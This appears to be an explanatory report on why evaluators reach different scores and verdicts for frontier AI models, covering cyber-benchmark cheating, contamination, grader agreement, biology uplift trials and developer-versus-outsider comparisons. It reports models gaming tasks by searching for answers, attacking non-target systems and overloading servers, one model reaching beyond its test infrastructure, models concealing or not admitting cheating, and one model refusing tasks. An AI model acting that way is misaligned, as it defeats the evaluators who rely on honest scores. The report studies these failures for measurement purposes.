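In some tasks in CVE-Bench, one of CAISI's benchmarks, the model has to take a server offline by using a particular known vulnerability. Several models overloaded the server instead, and CAISI counted this as cheating. An evaluator who asked only whether the model had broken a stated rule could count the same run as a success, which would raise the model's score. Both positions are reasonable, because the run doesn't show that the model can exploit the vulnerability, but an attacker who wants a server offline doesn't care which weakness they use.

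Evaluators must also decide what to do with failed attempts to cheat, which CAISI found to be much more common than successful ones. All 14 models in one of its analyses tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench challenge, and none guessed correctly. If a model guesses wrong and then solves the challenge properly, one evaluator may give it full credit while another voids the run.

Published cheating rates can also differ in whether they are a share of all runs or only of successful ones. Hamin and Edelman report that models solved the task by cheating in at least 0.3% of CAISI's Cybench runs and at least 4.8% of its CVE-Bench runs. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 offensive cyber tasks and found that 37.1% of successful runs involved cheating. Since 41.5% of runs were successful, that is about 15% of all runs, which is about 50 times CAISI's Cybench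 figure rather than more than 100 times. Newer models, different tasks and a more thorough search for cheating could all contribute to the remaining difference.

### How widely cheating rates differ between models

UK AISI used a language model to search the transcripts of its cyber tests for cheating. A transcript is the full record of what the tested model wrote, which tools it used and what they returned. All five models tried to cheat in some runs, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking systems that were not the target. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, based on 475 runs per model. UK AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the search may have missed some cases.

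These differences are fairly small. If all the runs were independent, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between Sol and Opus 4.7 about 8% of the time. Repeated attempts at the same tasks would weaken the evidence further. UK AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less often, and suggests that how developers train a model has a large influence.

The gaps are much wider in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates for the Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

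| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the tracker can distinguish the highest-ranked models from the lowest-ranked, but not every model from the one ranked next to it.

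Differences this wide can reverse a capability ranking. Suppose an automatic grader passes model X on 50% of tasks and model Y on 60%. If X never cheats and a third of Y's passes come from cheating, Y's success rate without cheating is 40%. Y would then rank above X only if the evaluator didn't check for cheating. CAISI describes this as a question of fairness, because a loophole puts models that follow the intent of the instructions at a disadvantage.

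In Kouremetis's results, the 22 models had an average success rate of 41.5% when cheating counted as success and 26.1% when it didn't. Cheating raised individual models' scores by as much as five times.

A low cheating rate on one set of tasks doesn't guarantee a low rate on another. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model METR had tested in its ReAct scaffold, but in UK AISI's tests Sol cheated slightly less than GPT-5.4. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) cites a METR finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of MirrorCode. Evaluators therefore have to check their own runs for cheating, because they can't correct a score with a cheating rate from someone else's test.

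Prompts also affect how often models cheat. In Kouremetis's study, the strictest warning lowered the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. Four models cheated more after a warning, but each model attempted each task only once per prompt, so those increases may be due to chance.

### Broken tasks and contamination

A broken task has a fault that makes its score misleading. It may be impossible to solve, or its grader may reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. UK AISI once ran a cyber task that was impossible because of a set-up error. The model was so persistent that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's test infrastructure. The score would show only a failure, which doesn't measure the model's skill at the intended task.

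Evaluators who treat broken tasks differently can report different scores from the same runs. For example, a model that solves 18 of 40 tasks scores 45%. If 4 of the unsolved tasks were impossible and the evaluator excludes them, the score becomes 18 of 36, or 50%.

Technical failures raise the same issue. Epoch AI notes that, because of infrastructure problems, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified when it tested two models in 2025. If a model solved 70% of those 477, its score on the full set could be from 67% to 71%. When requests fail because of the hosting company, Epoch AI normally reruns them until no errors remain. But when it compared hosts, it retried each failed request up to three times and counted it as a wrong answer if it still failed.

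Contamination means that a model's training data included test material, such as the tasks or their answers. The model may then reproduce a memorized solution instead of working it out. Suppose a model would solve 45% of 40 tasks without contamination, but its training data included the answers to 8 of them and it gets all 8 right. Its expected score is (8 + 0.45 × 32) / 40, or 56%. An evaluator using equally difficult private tasks would report 45%, so the two results would differ even though neither evaluator made a scoring mistake.

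CAISI treats finding answers during the test as a separate problem, which can happen even when the tasks are newer than the model. It discovered, for example, that agents had found the answer to a Cybench challenge in a configuration file that accidentally included it. CAISI also reports that when Scale AI blocked a website that hosts many benchmarks, scores fell by about 15%. An evaluator who allows internet access may therefore get a higher score than one who doesn't, partly because the model found answers online.

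Contamination from training is harder to detect, because the model can give the correct answer without doing anything suspicious. OpenAI recommends using private or newly written tasks and checking whether the model can reproduce details of a task before starting it. Two evaluators who both use a contaminated public benchmark may agree closely, since the leaked answers raise both scores.

### How to measure agreement between graders

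When people or models mark the answers, two graders can disagree about the same one. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of answers to which both give the same mark. It is misleading when successes are rare, because two graders who fail almost everything will agree almost all the time. Suppose two graders mark the same 200 attempts:

| | Grader 2: pass | Grader 2: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
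| Grader 1: pass | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Grader 1: fail | 6 | 184 | 190 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

They agree on 188 of the 200 attempts, or 94%. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each grader gave the same number of passes at random. Each grader passes 5% of the attempts and fails 95%, so p_e is 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905. Kappa is then (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.37. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

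If each grader had instead passed half of the attempts and they had still disagreed on 12, raw agreement would again be 94%, but kappa would be 0.88. The lower kappa in the first case reflects a real problem, because only 4 of the 16 attempts passed by at least one grader were passed by both. The two graders would give very different answers about which dangerous tasks the model can do.

Yet both graders report a success rate of 5%, so comparing their scores would show no disagreement. Kappa can also be higher when the success rates differ. Suppose grader 2 passes the same 10 attempts as grader 1 and another 12. Raw agreement is still 94% and kappa rises to 0.60, but the success rates are now 5% and 11%. With a capability threshold of 10%, the two graders would reach opposite verdicts despite the higher kappa. Evaluators should therefore publish the whole table, not just kappa.

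Krippendorff's alpha measures disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, and D_e is the disagreement expected if the marks were shuffled. In the table, D_o is 12/200, or 0.06. The graders gave 20 passes and 380 fails in total, so two marks drawn at random differ with probability 2 × (20/400) × (380/399), or about 0.095. Alpha is then 0.37, about the same as kappa.

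Alpha is more useful than kappa when there are more than two graders, when some graders have marked only part of the answers, or when the marks are on a scale. On a scale from 1 to 5, it can give more weight to a disagreement between 1 and 5 than to one between 4 and 5. It would therefore suit scores like the helpfulness scores US AISI gave when it tested Sonnet's safeguards in 2024.

High values of kappa and alpha don't show that the graders are right, because two copies of the same model will probably make many of the same mistakes.

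### Language models as graders

Many evaluators use a language model as the grader because people are slow and expensive. The grader's mistakes matter most when successes are rare. Suppose it passes 90% of genuine successes and wrongly passes 3% of failures. If the true success rate is 5%, the reported rate is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.03, or 7.4%, and nearly 40% of the passes are mistakes. If the true rate is 50%, the reported rate is 46.5%, so the same grader exaggerates a weak model's ability and slightly understates a stronger one's.

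Two evaluators can also get different scores because they use different graders. Epoch AI reports that when a benchmark uses a second model to grade answers or play the user, the choice of that model can have a sizable effect on the score.

UK AISI's *LLM judges on trial* (2025) introduces a statistical framework for assessing how reliable a model grader is while also answering a study's main question. One simple way to do both would be to add the grader to an equation like the one for HiBayES:

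log(p / (1−p)) = overall level + tested model + grader + (tested model × grader)

Here p is the chance that an answer gets a pass. If human experts and a model grader mark some of the same answers, the third term shows whether the grader is more lenient than the experts. The last term shows whether the grader is more lenient towards some tested models than others, which could change their ranking. An evaluator who checks the grader in a separate study and then treats its marks as correct would leave the grader's errors out of the final error bars.

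Replacing the model grader with an automatic program doesn't remove the problem, because a program can check only what the evaluator specified. In follow-up work, METR found that agents performed substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. An agent's code might pass every test and still be unusable in a real project. Two evaluators, one using tests and the other an expert reviewer, could therefore reach opposite results on the same work even if the agent didn't cheat.

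### What transcripts reveal

A pass rate shows how often a model succeeded, but not how it succeeded or why it failed. To find this out, UK AISI analysed 6,390 transcripts from nine anonymised models, each of which attempted 71 capture-the-flag challenges ten times. Its staff read a sample of failed attempts, then used keyword searches, message counts and a language model to look for the same problems in other transcripts.

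One model refused the task in at least 30% of its attempts. It submitted many of its refusals through the answer tool, which it used about 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The grader recorded these refusals as ordinary failures. UK AISI concluded that it could not say whether the model could solve challenges it had not tried.

Other problems were less obvious. Some models gave up partway through and asked a non-existent user for help. One developer's reasoning models hardly reasoned, although UK AISI had set reasoning to "high". A second evaluator whose set-up avoided these faults could have got better results from the same models, and readers could not have told why from the two scores alone.

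Transcripts are also the main evidence of cheating, because the tested models don't reliably report it. When UK AISI asked models about their behaviour, the models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

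Reading every transcript by hand is impractical, so evaluators use language models to search them. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes giving the reviewing model a list of known kinds of cheating for each benchmark, with examples of what does and doesn't count. People then checked every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported.

The evidence on how well reviewers detect cheating is mixed. *EvilGenie* (Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared model reviewers with human review on programming tasks and found the models highly effective in unambiguous cases. Adding hidden tests for the agent's code improved detection only slightly. But *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) warns that both people and models can be unreliable at spotting cheating. It instead plants shortcuts in the tasks and uses software to detect when a model takes one. This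 gives a reliable count for the planted shortcuts, but evaluators still need to search for others.

Two evaluators can report different scores for the same model because one detects more of its cheating. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 runs but cheated in 20 of those 60. If both evaluators count detected cheating as failure, one who detects 18 of the 20 cases reports a score of 42%, and one who detects 10 reports 50%.

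The score also depends on which transcripts evaluators read. Suppose a model passes 20 of 40 tasks. One evaluator reads only the passes, finds 3 that involved cheating and reports 17 of 40, or 42.5%. Another reads only the failures, finds 3 correct answers that the grader had rejected and reports 23 of 40, or 57.5%. Both corrections are justified, but the scores for the same runs differ by 15 percentage points. If both evaluators had read all the transcripts, they would both have reported 20 of 40. Evaluators should also publish the original score and the number of corrections in each direction, so readers can recalculate the result under another evaluator's rules.

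## Biology tests that depend on people

A program can usually check whether a model found the flag or took over the network in a cyber test, but few biology tests work that way. Evaluators can't ask a model to make a pathogen, so they ask it questions about laboratory work, have experts judge its written plans, or measure how much it helps a person with a safer task. The most relevant questions are often the most dangerous to publish, so evaluators may keep details of their tests and results secret. UK AISI, for example, withheld its biology findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. Readers may therefore be unable to tell whether two evaluators used different questions, graders or human participants.

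### The same benchmark in different versions

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from SecureBio, asks how to fix problems in laboratory procedures. In October 2025, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three developers' model reports with STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks. All three reports, from spring 2025, included some form of the VCT:

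| Model report | Answer format | Expert baseline | Labelled confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | Single-select | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | Multiple-response | Yes | No |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Single-select | No | Yes |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also used an early set of questions that differs slightly from the final one.

In the single-select format, the model picks one correct answer. In the multiple-response format, which SecureBio recommends, it must judge every statement correctly to get any credit. With five options, guessing succeeds 20% of the time in the first format and 3% (1 in 32) in the second.

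The question format can hide progress between models. OpenAI reported 59% for both o3 and the older o1 on the single-select version. When SecureBio tested them on the multiple-response version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on the easier, single-select version may have reached a ceiling. The multiple-response version also magnifies small differences in accuracy per statement. If a model judges each of five statements correctly with probability a, independently of the others, it gets the whole question right with probability a⁵. Scores of 35% and 44% then correspond to 81% and 85% accuracy per statement, so a gain of 4 points per statement becomes 9 points per question.

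*Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model's VCT score as 57.4%, next to an expert baseline of 22.1%. That baseline matches the multiple-response version of the test, on which o3 scored 44%. A reader who ignores the format could instead compare 57.4% with the 59% that OpenAI reported for o3 a year earlier and conclude that models have got worse.

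Google DeepMind's report had no expert baseline for any of its biology and chemistry benchmarks. When Reed and colleagues added published baselines, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. The comparison is uneven, because the experts had taken a harder version of the VCT than Gemini did.

The differences extend beyond the VCT. OpenAI changed ProtocolQA, a set of questions about laboratory procedures, from multiple choice to open-ended answers, though it explained the change clearly. Anthropic used a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons and published no examples, so readers can't tell whether a high score reflects recall of facts or an ability to plan.

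For 16 of STREAM's 23 criteria, at least one benchmark description in the three reports met the criterion at least in part, and for 8 of those, at least one met it in full. No report met the other seven, which include giving an example question and describing elicitation in full. The best single description met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least in part in the o3 report, 11 of 23 in the Opus 4 report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who helped write STREAM, acknowledge that others could apply it differently. For most benchmarks, two of them judged each criterion separately before all three settled any disagreements, and they invited the companies to object. Their findings cover three reports from one season, and they think reporting has become more detailed over time.

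### Experts as graders

There is no single correct way to write a laboratory plan, so somebody has to decide which omissions would make it fail. UK AISI uses language models to score plans on a 10-point feasibility scale, where a score below 5 means an essential component is missing. The institute has tested selected plans in a laboratory to validate the scale.

Graders who apply a pass mark disagree most about borderline plans. Suppose two graders' scores each contain independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. They reach opposite verdicts half the time on a plan that deserves exactly the pass mark, but less than 5% of the time on one that deserves 2 points more. If a model's plans cluster around the pass mark, its success rate depends heavily on the grader.

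Expert baselines also depend on the conditions experts work under. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had language models with experts who didn't. The novices scored higher on three of the four benchmarks with an expert baseline, including the VCT (27.7% against 22.2%). The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult colleagues. If another evaluator gave experts a day and let them consult a colleague, the same novices might score below the baseline.

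### Trials in laboratories and on computers

In early 2025, o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026), but nobody knew whether it could help a novice do the laboratory work. The research group Active Site tested this with 153 novices between June and August 2025, as reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The group randomly gave 77 participants language models as well as the internet, and the other 76 the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks that model the process of making a virus. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

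*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which used a routine bacterial procedure. Zhang and colleagues tested only computer-based work, using eight sets of biology questions and design tasks. They recruited two groups of novices. The 10 from outside science and engineering alternated between working with and without models, while the 47 with technical backgrounds were each assigned to one condition. UK AISI's study of plans for recovering a virus also tested written work rather than laboratory skill.

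| Study | Participants | Models | Success with models | Success with internet only | Effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, laboratory | 153 novices | o3, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and others | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | Risk ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues, laboratory | 10 novices | o1 | 3 of 5 on first attempt | 1 of 5 on first attempt | Odds ratio 6 (roughly 0.4 to 100, calculated from the counts) |
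| Zhang and colleagues, computer | 57 novices | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and others | About 17% | About 5% | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |
| UK AISI, written plans | Non-experts | Frontier models | – | – | Odds ratio 4.7 (2.8 to 7.9) |

The last column mixes risk ratios, which divide one success rate by the other, with odds ratios, which divide one group's odds, p/(1−p), by the other's. Zhang and colleagues describe their assisted novices as 4.16 times more accurate, but a rise in the success rate from 5% to 17% is only about a 3.4-fold increase.

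The gap in the Los Alamos pilot was 3 in 5 against 1 in 5, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. Specialists helped participants who got stuck. The paper gives the internet group's total after two attempts as three of five, but the attempts it describes add up to two of five.

The Active Site trial was larger and better controlled, but its results still depend on how the researchers counted dropouts. On the cell culture task, 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without (P = 0.059). These rates count the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as failures unless they had already succeeded. Among the 128 who attended regularly, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (P = 0.025). Two evaluators with different rules for dropouts could therefore have disagreed about whether the difference was statistically significant.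 Hong and colleagues also lowered the pass mark for another task fivefold after the study, though before they knew which participants had used models.

### Why the trials point different ways

Low statistical power explains part of the difference. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, a risk ratio of 2.1, but the tasks were much harder than expected. The 95% interval for the risk ratio extends to 2.62, so the trial did not rule out the relative effect it was planned to detect. Hong and colleagues estimate that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

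But low power can't easily explain the whole gap between the laboratory and computer-based results. If an odds ratio of 4.16 applied to the 6.6% success rate in Active Site's internet group, about 23% of the participants with models would have succeeded, or 17 or 18 people instead of 4. When both results are expressed as odds ratios, chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time. In the cell culture task, where many people succeeded, the odds ratio was also below 4.16, at about 1.8 with an interval from 0.9 to 3.5.

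Task realism is the most obvious remaining explanation. A novice can get full credit on a question set by copying the model's answer, but in a laboratory they also have to carry out the procedure. Both of Active Site's groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos show manual technique better than text does.

Participants also had trouble with work that required no manual skill. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues reported a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND of the trial's chat transcripts and notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* One task began with choosing the right materials, which participants could do entirely on a computer. Of the 60 people with models who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having chosen correctly. But many had also requested wrong materials and then used them. Judged by what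 they used in their last attempt, only 33 had chosen correctly, and 29 of those had also picked a suitable method.

The two analyses agree on only 37 of the 60 participants (a kappa of about 0.16) because one scored what people requested and the other scored what they used. The choice of measure affects the explanation for the null result. Twelve people completed the task, 21% of the original 56 but 41% of the 29 with a workable plan. Poor advice from the models therefore seems to have caused some failures that looked like a lack of manual skill. The 41% may overstate how well the others would have done with a workable plan, since people who found one may also have been better at laboratory work.

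The measured benefit of a model also depends on the help available to the comparison group. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models made no clear difference on Long-Form Virology, where novices scored 53.4% with them and 58.2% without. Everyone had received the key scientific paper, so the models had less left to find. An evaluator who left out the paper might have measured a large benefit from the same models. This result is weak evidence, though, because the researchers accidentally omitted part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused.

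Participants' limited skill with AI probably lowered the measured effect in both the laboratory and computer studies. Active Site gave everyone four hours of training, yet 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded an image for analysis. On a molecular biology benchmark in the computer study, novices using models scored 25.3% while the best model alone scored 49.2%, so a more skilled user could have got more from the same models.

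Evidence is mixed on whether using a model more helps novices succeed. UK AISI reports that in its internal laboratory studies, novices who interacted more with a model were more likely to succeed, but it had not published the full results. Hong and colleagues found no clear relationship for cell culture, although their interval for the odds ratio, 0.71 to 2.73, does not rule one out. Neither comparison can show whether heavier use improves success, because a determined participant might both ask more questions and work harder in the laboratory.

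Model age doesn't explain the conflict. The Active Site and computer-based studies used many of the same models, and the Los Alamos pilot used an older one but got a more favourable result. But because the trials tested older models, they show less about current ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes in the transcripts and respond better to poorly written prompts. They expect a new trial could find a larger benefit, but correct advice in a transcript test doesn't show that a novice would carry it out successfully.

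### Trials by a developer and by outside groups

Anthropic has run trials similar to the outside studies of written work. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists Anthropic as the only one of seven developers with a reported trial of this kind. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some groups had only the internet, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

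In earlier trials, Anthropic staff and outside participants who used Claude seemed to do better than people with only the internet. But *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that even the best plan from a participant using Claude contained critical mistakes that would make it fail.

UK AISI and Anthropic both found that models helped people write better plans, although UK AISI's result sounds more alarming. UK AISI asked whether a plan for one laboratory procedure was feasible, while Anthropic asked about a much longer chain of steps, any of which could fail. If a model raised the chance of getting each of ten independent steps right from 50% to 80%, the chance of getting all ten right would still be only 11%. One evaluator could therefore report a large benefit and the other an unworkable plan without contradicting each other.

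The system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial that is a closer counterpart to UK AISI's study. Participants wrote a virology protocol, but they were PhD-level biologists, so the trial measured help to experts rather than novices. Those with a model earned 64% of the available credit on average, compared with 37% for those with only the internet, but nobody produced a complete protocol.

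The results for successive models are less consistent. Participants' protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with Opus 4.5. The older Opus model did better than its successor. With small groups, one or two unusually able participants could produce a difference of that size, so an outside evaluator who repeated the trial with new participants might easily rank the models differently.

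### Two null results together

Neither laboratory study found a statistically significant benefit on its main outcome, and it is tempting to count them as two pieces of evidence that models don't help. Combining their numbers shows why that is a mistake. A standard method averages the logarithms of the odds ratios and gives more weight to the more precise study:

ln(OR) = (w1·ln(OR1) + w2·ln(OR2)) / (w1 + w2)

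Each weight w is 1 divided by the squared standard error of that study's log odds ratio. The Active Site trial has an odds ratio of 0.78, with an approximate interval from 0.2 to 3.0. Adding the Los Alamos pilot raises the estimate to 1.1, with an interval from 0.3 to 3.9. The combined data are compatible with a larger benefit than the first trial alone, even though the second result was also null, because the second study's estimate favoured the models. The tasks and models differ too much for the combined figure to be a serious estimate of either effect.

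Even two large trials can both miss a real benefit. A trial like Active Site's has a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so two independent trials would both miss it 41% of the time (0.64²). They would both miss a tripling about 7% of the time. A trial would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6% to 12%.

Researchers can learn more from the same number of people by also recording partial progress. Participants with models did better on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. They also pooled the tasks and estimated that models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned one. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular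 biology?* likewise describes a positive trend that isn't statistically significant.

The laboratory evidence counts against a very large effect from mid-2025 models. If models had multiplied the success rate by five, about 25 of the 77 assisted participants in the Active Site trial should have completed the core tasks, but only 4 did. This matters for policy because the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a future fivefold result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their forecasts of biological risk also converged after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. That agreement is based partly on a single trial, and newer models have since overtaken the ones it tested.

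## Developers' conclusions compared with those of outside evaluators

A developer knows more about its model than any outsider does, but it benefits when a test finds the model safe. If an outside evaluator tests the same model and agrees, readers tend to treat the agreement as confirmation, but it confirms less the more the evaluator relied on the developer's tasks, data and assurances.

### Scores for the same model

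In 2025, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on part of a METR suite of AI research tasks, where 100% is very roughly the performance of a human expert. The model scored 24%. Its predecessor, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21%, but METR had earlier measured 51% for it on the same tasks. Anthropic wrote that its scores were "not directly comparable to METR's reported scores" because of differences in infrastructure, which it aimed to reduce later. One critic called this obfuscation and argued that Anthropic should have mentioned METR's results and discussed how much of the gap came from its own weaker elicitation.

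The criticism is fair, because the two evaluators' scores for one model differed by 30 points, ten times the 3-point gap between the two models. Anthropic's scores could still show which of its models was better, but they were a poor guide to how close either model came to an expert, and a safety decision depends on that. Unless chance or cheating inflated METR's score for the older model, it was the better estimate of what that model could do.

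Other developers and outsiders have also published different scores for the same model:

| Model and test | Developer's score | Outsider's score | Likely source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AI research tasks | 21% | METR: 51% | Infrastructure and elicitation |
| o3, Virology Capabilities Test | 59% | SecureBio: 44% | Answer format |
| o1, Virology Capabilities Test | 59% | SecureBio: 35% | Answer format |
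| Claude Mythos 5, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0% | OpenAI: 84.3% | Possibly the scaffold |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPQA-Diamond | DeepSeek's published score | CAISI reproduced it | – |

These few cases don't show that developers consistently score their models higher or lower than outsiders do. The one match shows that DeepSeek reported that score accurately, but the model was still further behind US models on CAISI's wider set of benchmarks than DeepSeek's figures implied.

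### Verdicts for the same model

| Model | Question | Developer's verdict | Outsider's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Catastrophic risk from automated research | Very low | METR: very low, but Anthropic's evidence was inadequate |
| Anthropic's models as of 15 July 2026 | Catastrophic risk from automated research | Low | METR: low |
| The same models | Early warning threshold for automated AI research | AI had not yet doubled the speed of research | METR: plausibly crossed |
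| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's Critical level for cyber | "Cannot rule out" | Irregular and UK AISI: evidence in both directions |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Lag behind leading US models | About 2 months | CAISI: about 8 months |

The Opus 4.6 row comes from a review by METR (2026) of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey of how staff used the model. METR objected that the survey had a small sample and coarse questions, and that Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it fully. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own test results and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any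 key field.

METR's agreement rests partly on separate measurements, so it is more informative than an endorsement of Anthropic's argument would have been. The absence of public reports is weaker evidence, because a company that had automated part of its research might not announce it.

The cyber case is unusual because OpenAI's conclusion was at least as cautious as the outside evidence required. The results from Irregular and UK AISI don't establish whether GPT-6 Astra meets OpenAI's definition of Critical. OpenAI chose a standard of proof that required it to treat that uncertainty as a reason for caution, so the comparison depends as much on the standard as on the model.

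### Close estimates with different verdicts

The two sides disagreed about Anthropic's early warning threshold although their estimates were close. In its public August 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought the true figure was more likely lower than higher, but found a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

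If the threshold lies at a doubling, as Anthropic's wording suggests, an estimate of 1.97 can't show which side of it the models were on, so "not yet" and "plausibly crossed" describe nearly the same evidence. But the public wording left out the uncertainty, and *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's view that the public report understated the acceleration overall. METR nevertheless agreed that the catastrophic risk was low in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

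METR also made its own estimate for October. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on this index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other assumptions about task difficulty gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

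The factors also measure different things, since METR's factor of 2 covers all causes of faster progress, while Anthropic's statement was about AI's contribution. METR attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI. If AI supplied 80% of a rise from 1 to 2, its contribution alone would be a factor of about 1.8, less than a doubling. Two evaluators could therefore accept the same data and reach different verdicts if one counts the total speed-up and the other counts only AI's share.

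### Different estimates with the same verdict

When a model is far from a threshold, evaluators can get very different scores and still agree on the verdict. METR's test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, in November 2025 is an example. METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon under several sets of assumptions:

| Assumption | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Codex scaffold, on a slightly different set of tasks | Under 1 hour |
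| METR's standard method | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| Leaving out 7 tasks that METR considered faulty | 3 hours 28 minutes |
| Counting cheating as success | About 3 hours 50 minutes |
| Leaving out the faulty tasks and counting cheating as success | About 5 hours 15 minutes |

An evaluator who used the last method would have reported a time horizon more than five times as long as an evaluator who used Codex would have. Both could have concluded that the model posed little risk of automating AI research, because METR considered even a time horizon of 20 hours too short for catastrophic risk of that kind.

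METR's conclusion also covered the following six months, for which the margin was smaller. From the standard estimate, METR projected a worst case of 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. Starting from 5 hours and 15 minutes, with the same rate of growth, would raise the worst case to roughly 26 hours, which is above the 20 hours METR had judged acceptable. Two evaluators could therefore agree about the current model but disagree about its successors, although a result above 20 hours would not necessarily mean that a model was dangerous.

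### METR's verdict on GPT-5.6 Sol

The same argument no longer worked for GPT-5.6 Sol. The interval for METR's standard estimate included 20 hours, and METR did not trust any of its estimates for the model. METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

METR based that verdict on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Together, these suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research. If those models were still well short of Critical, a model only slightly ahead of them would be too, even if nobody could measure its time horizon precisely.

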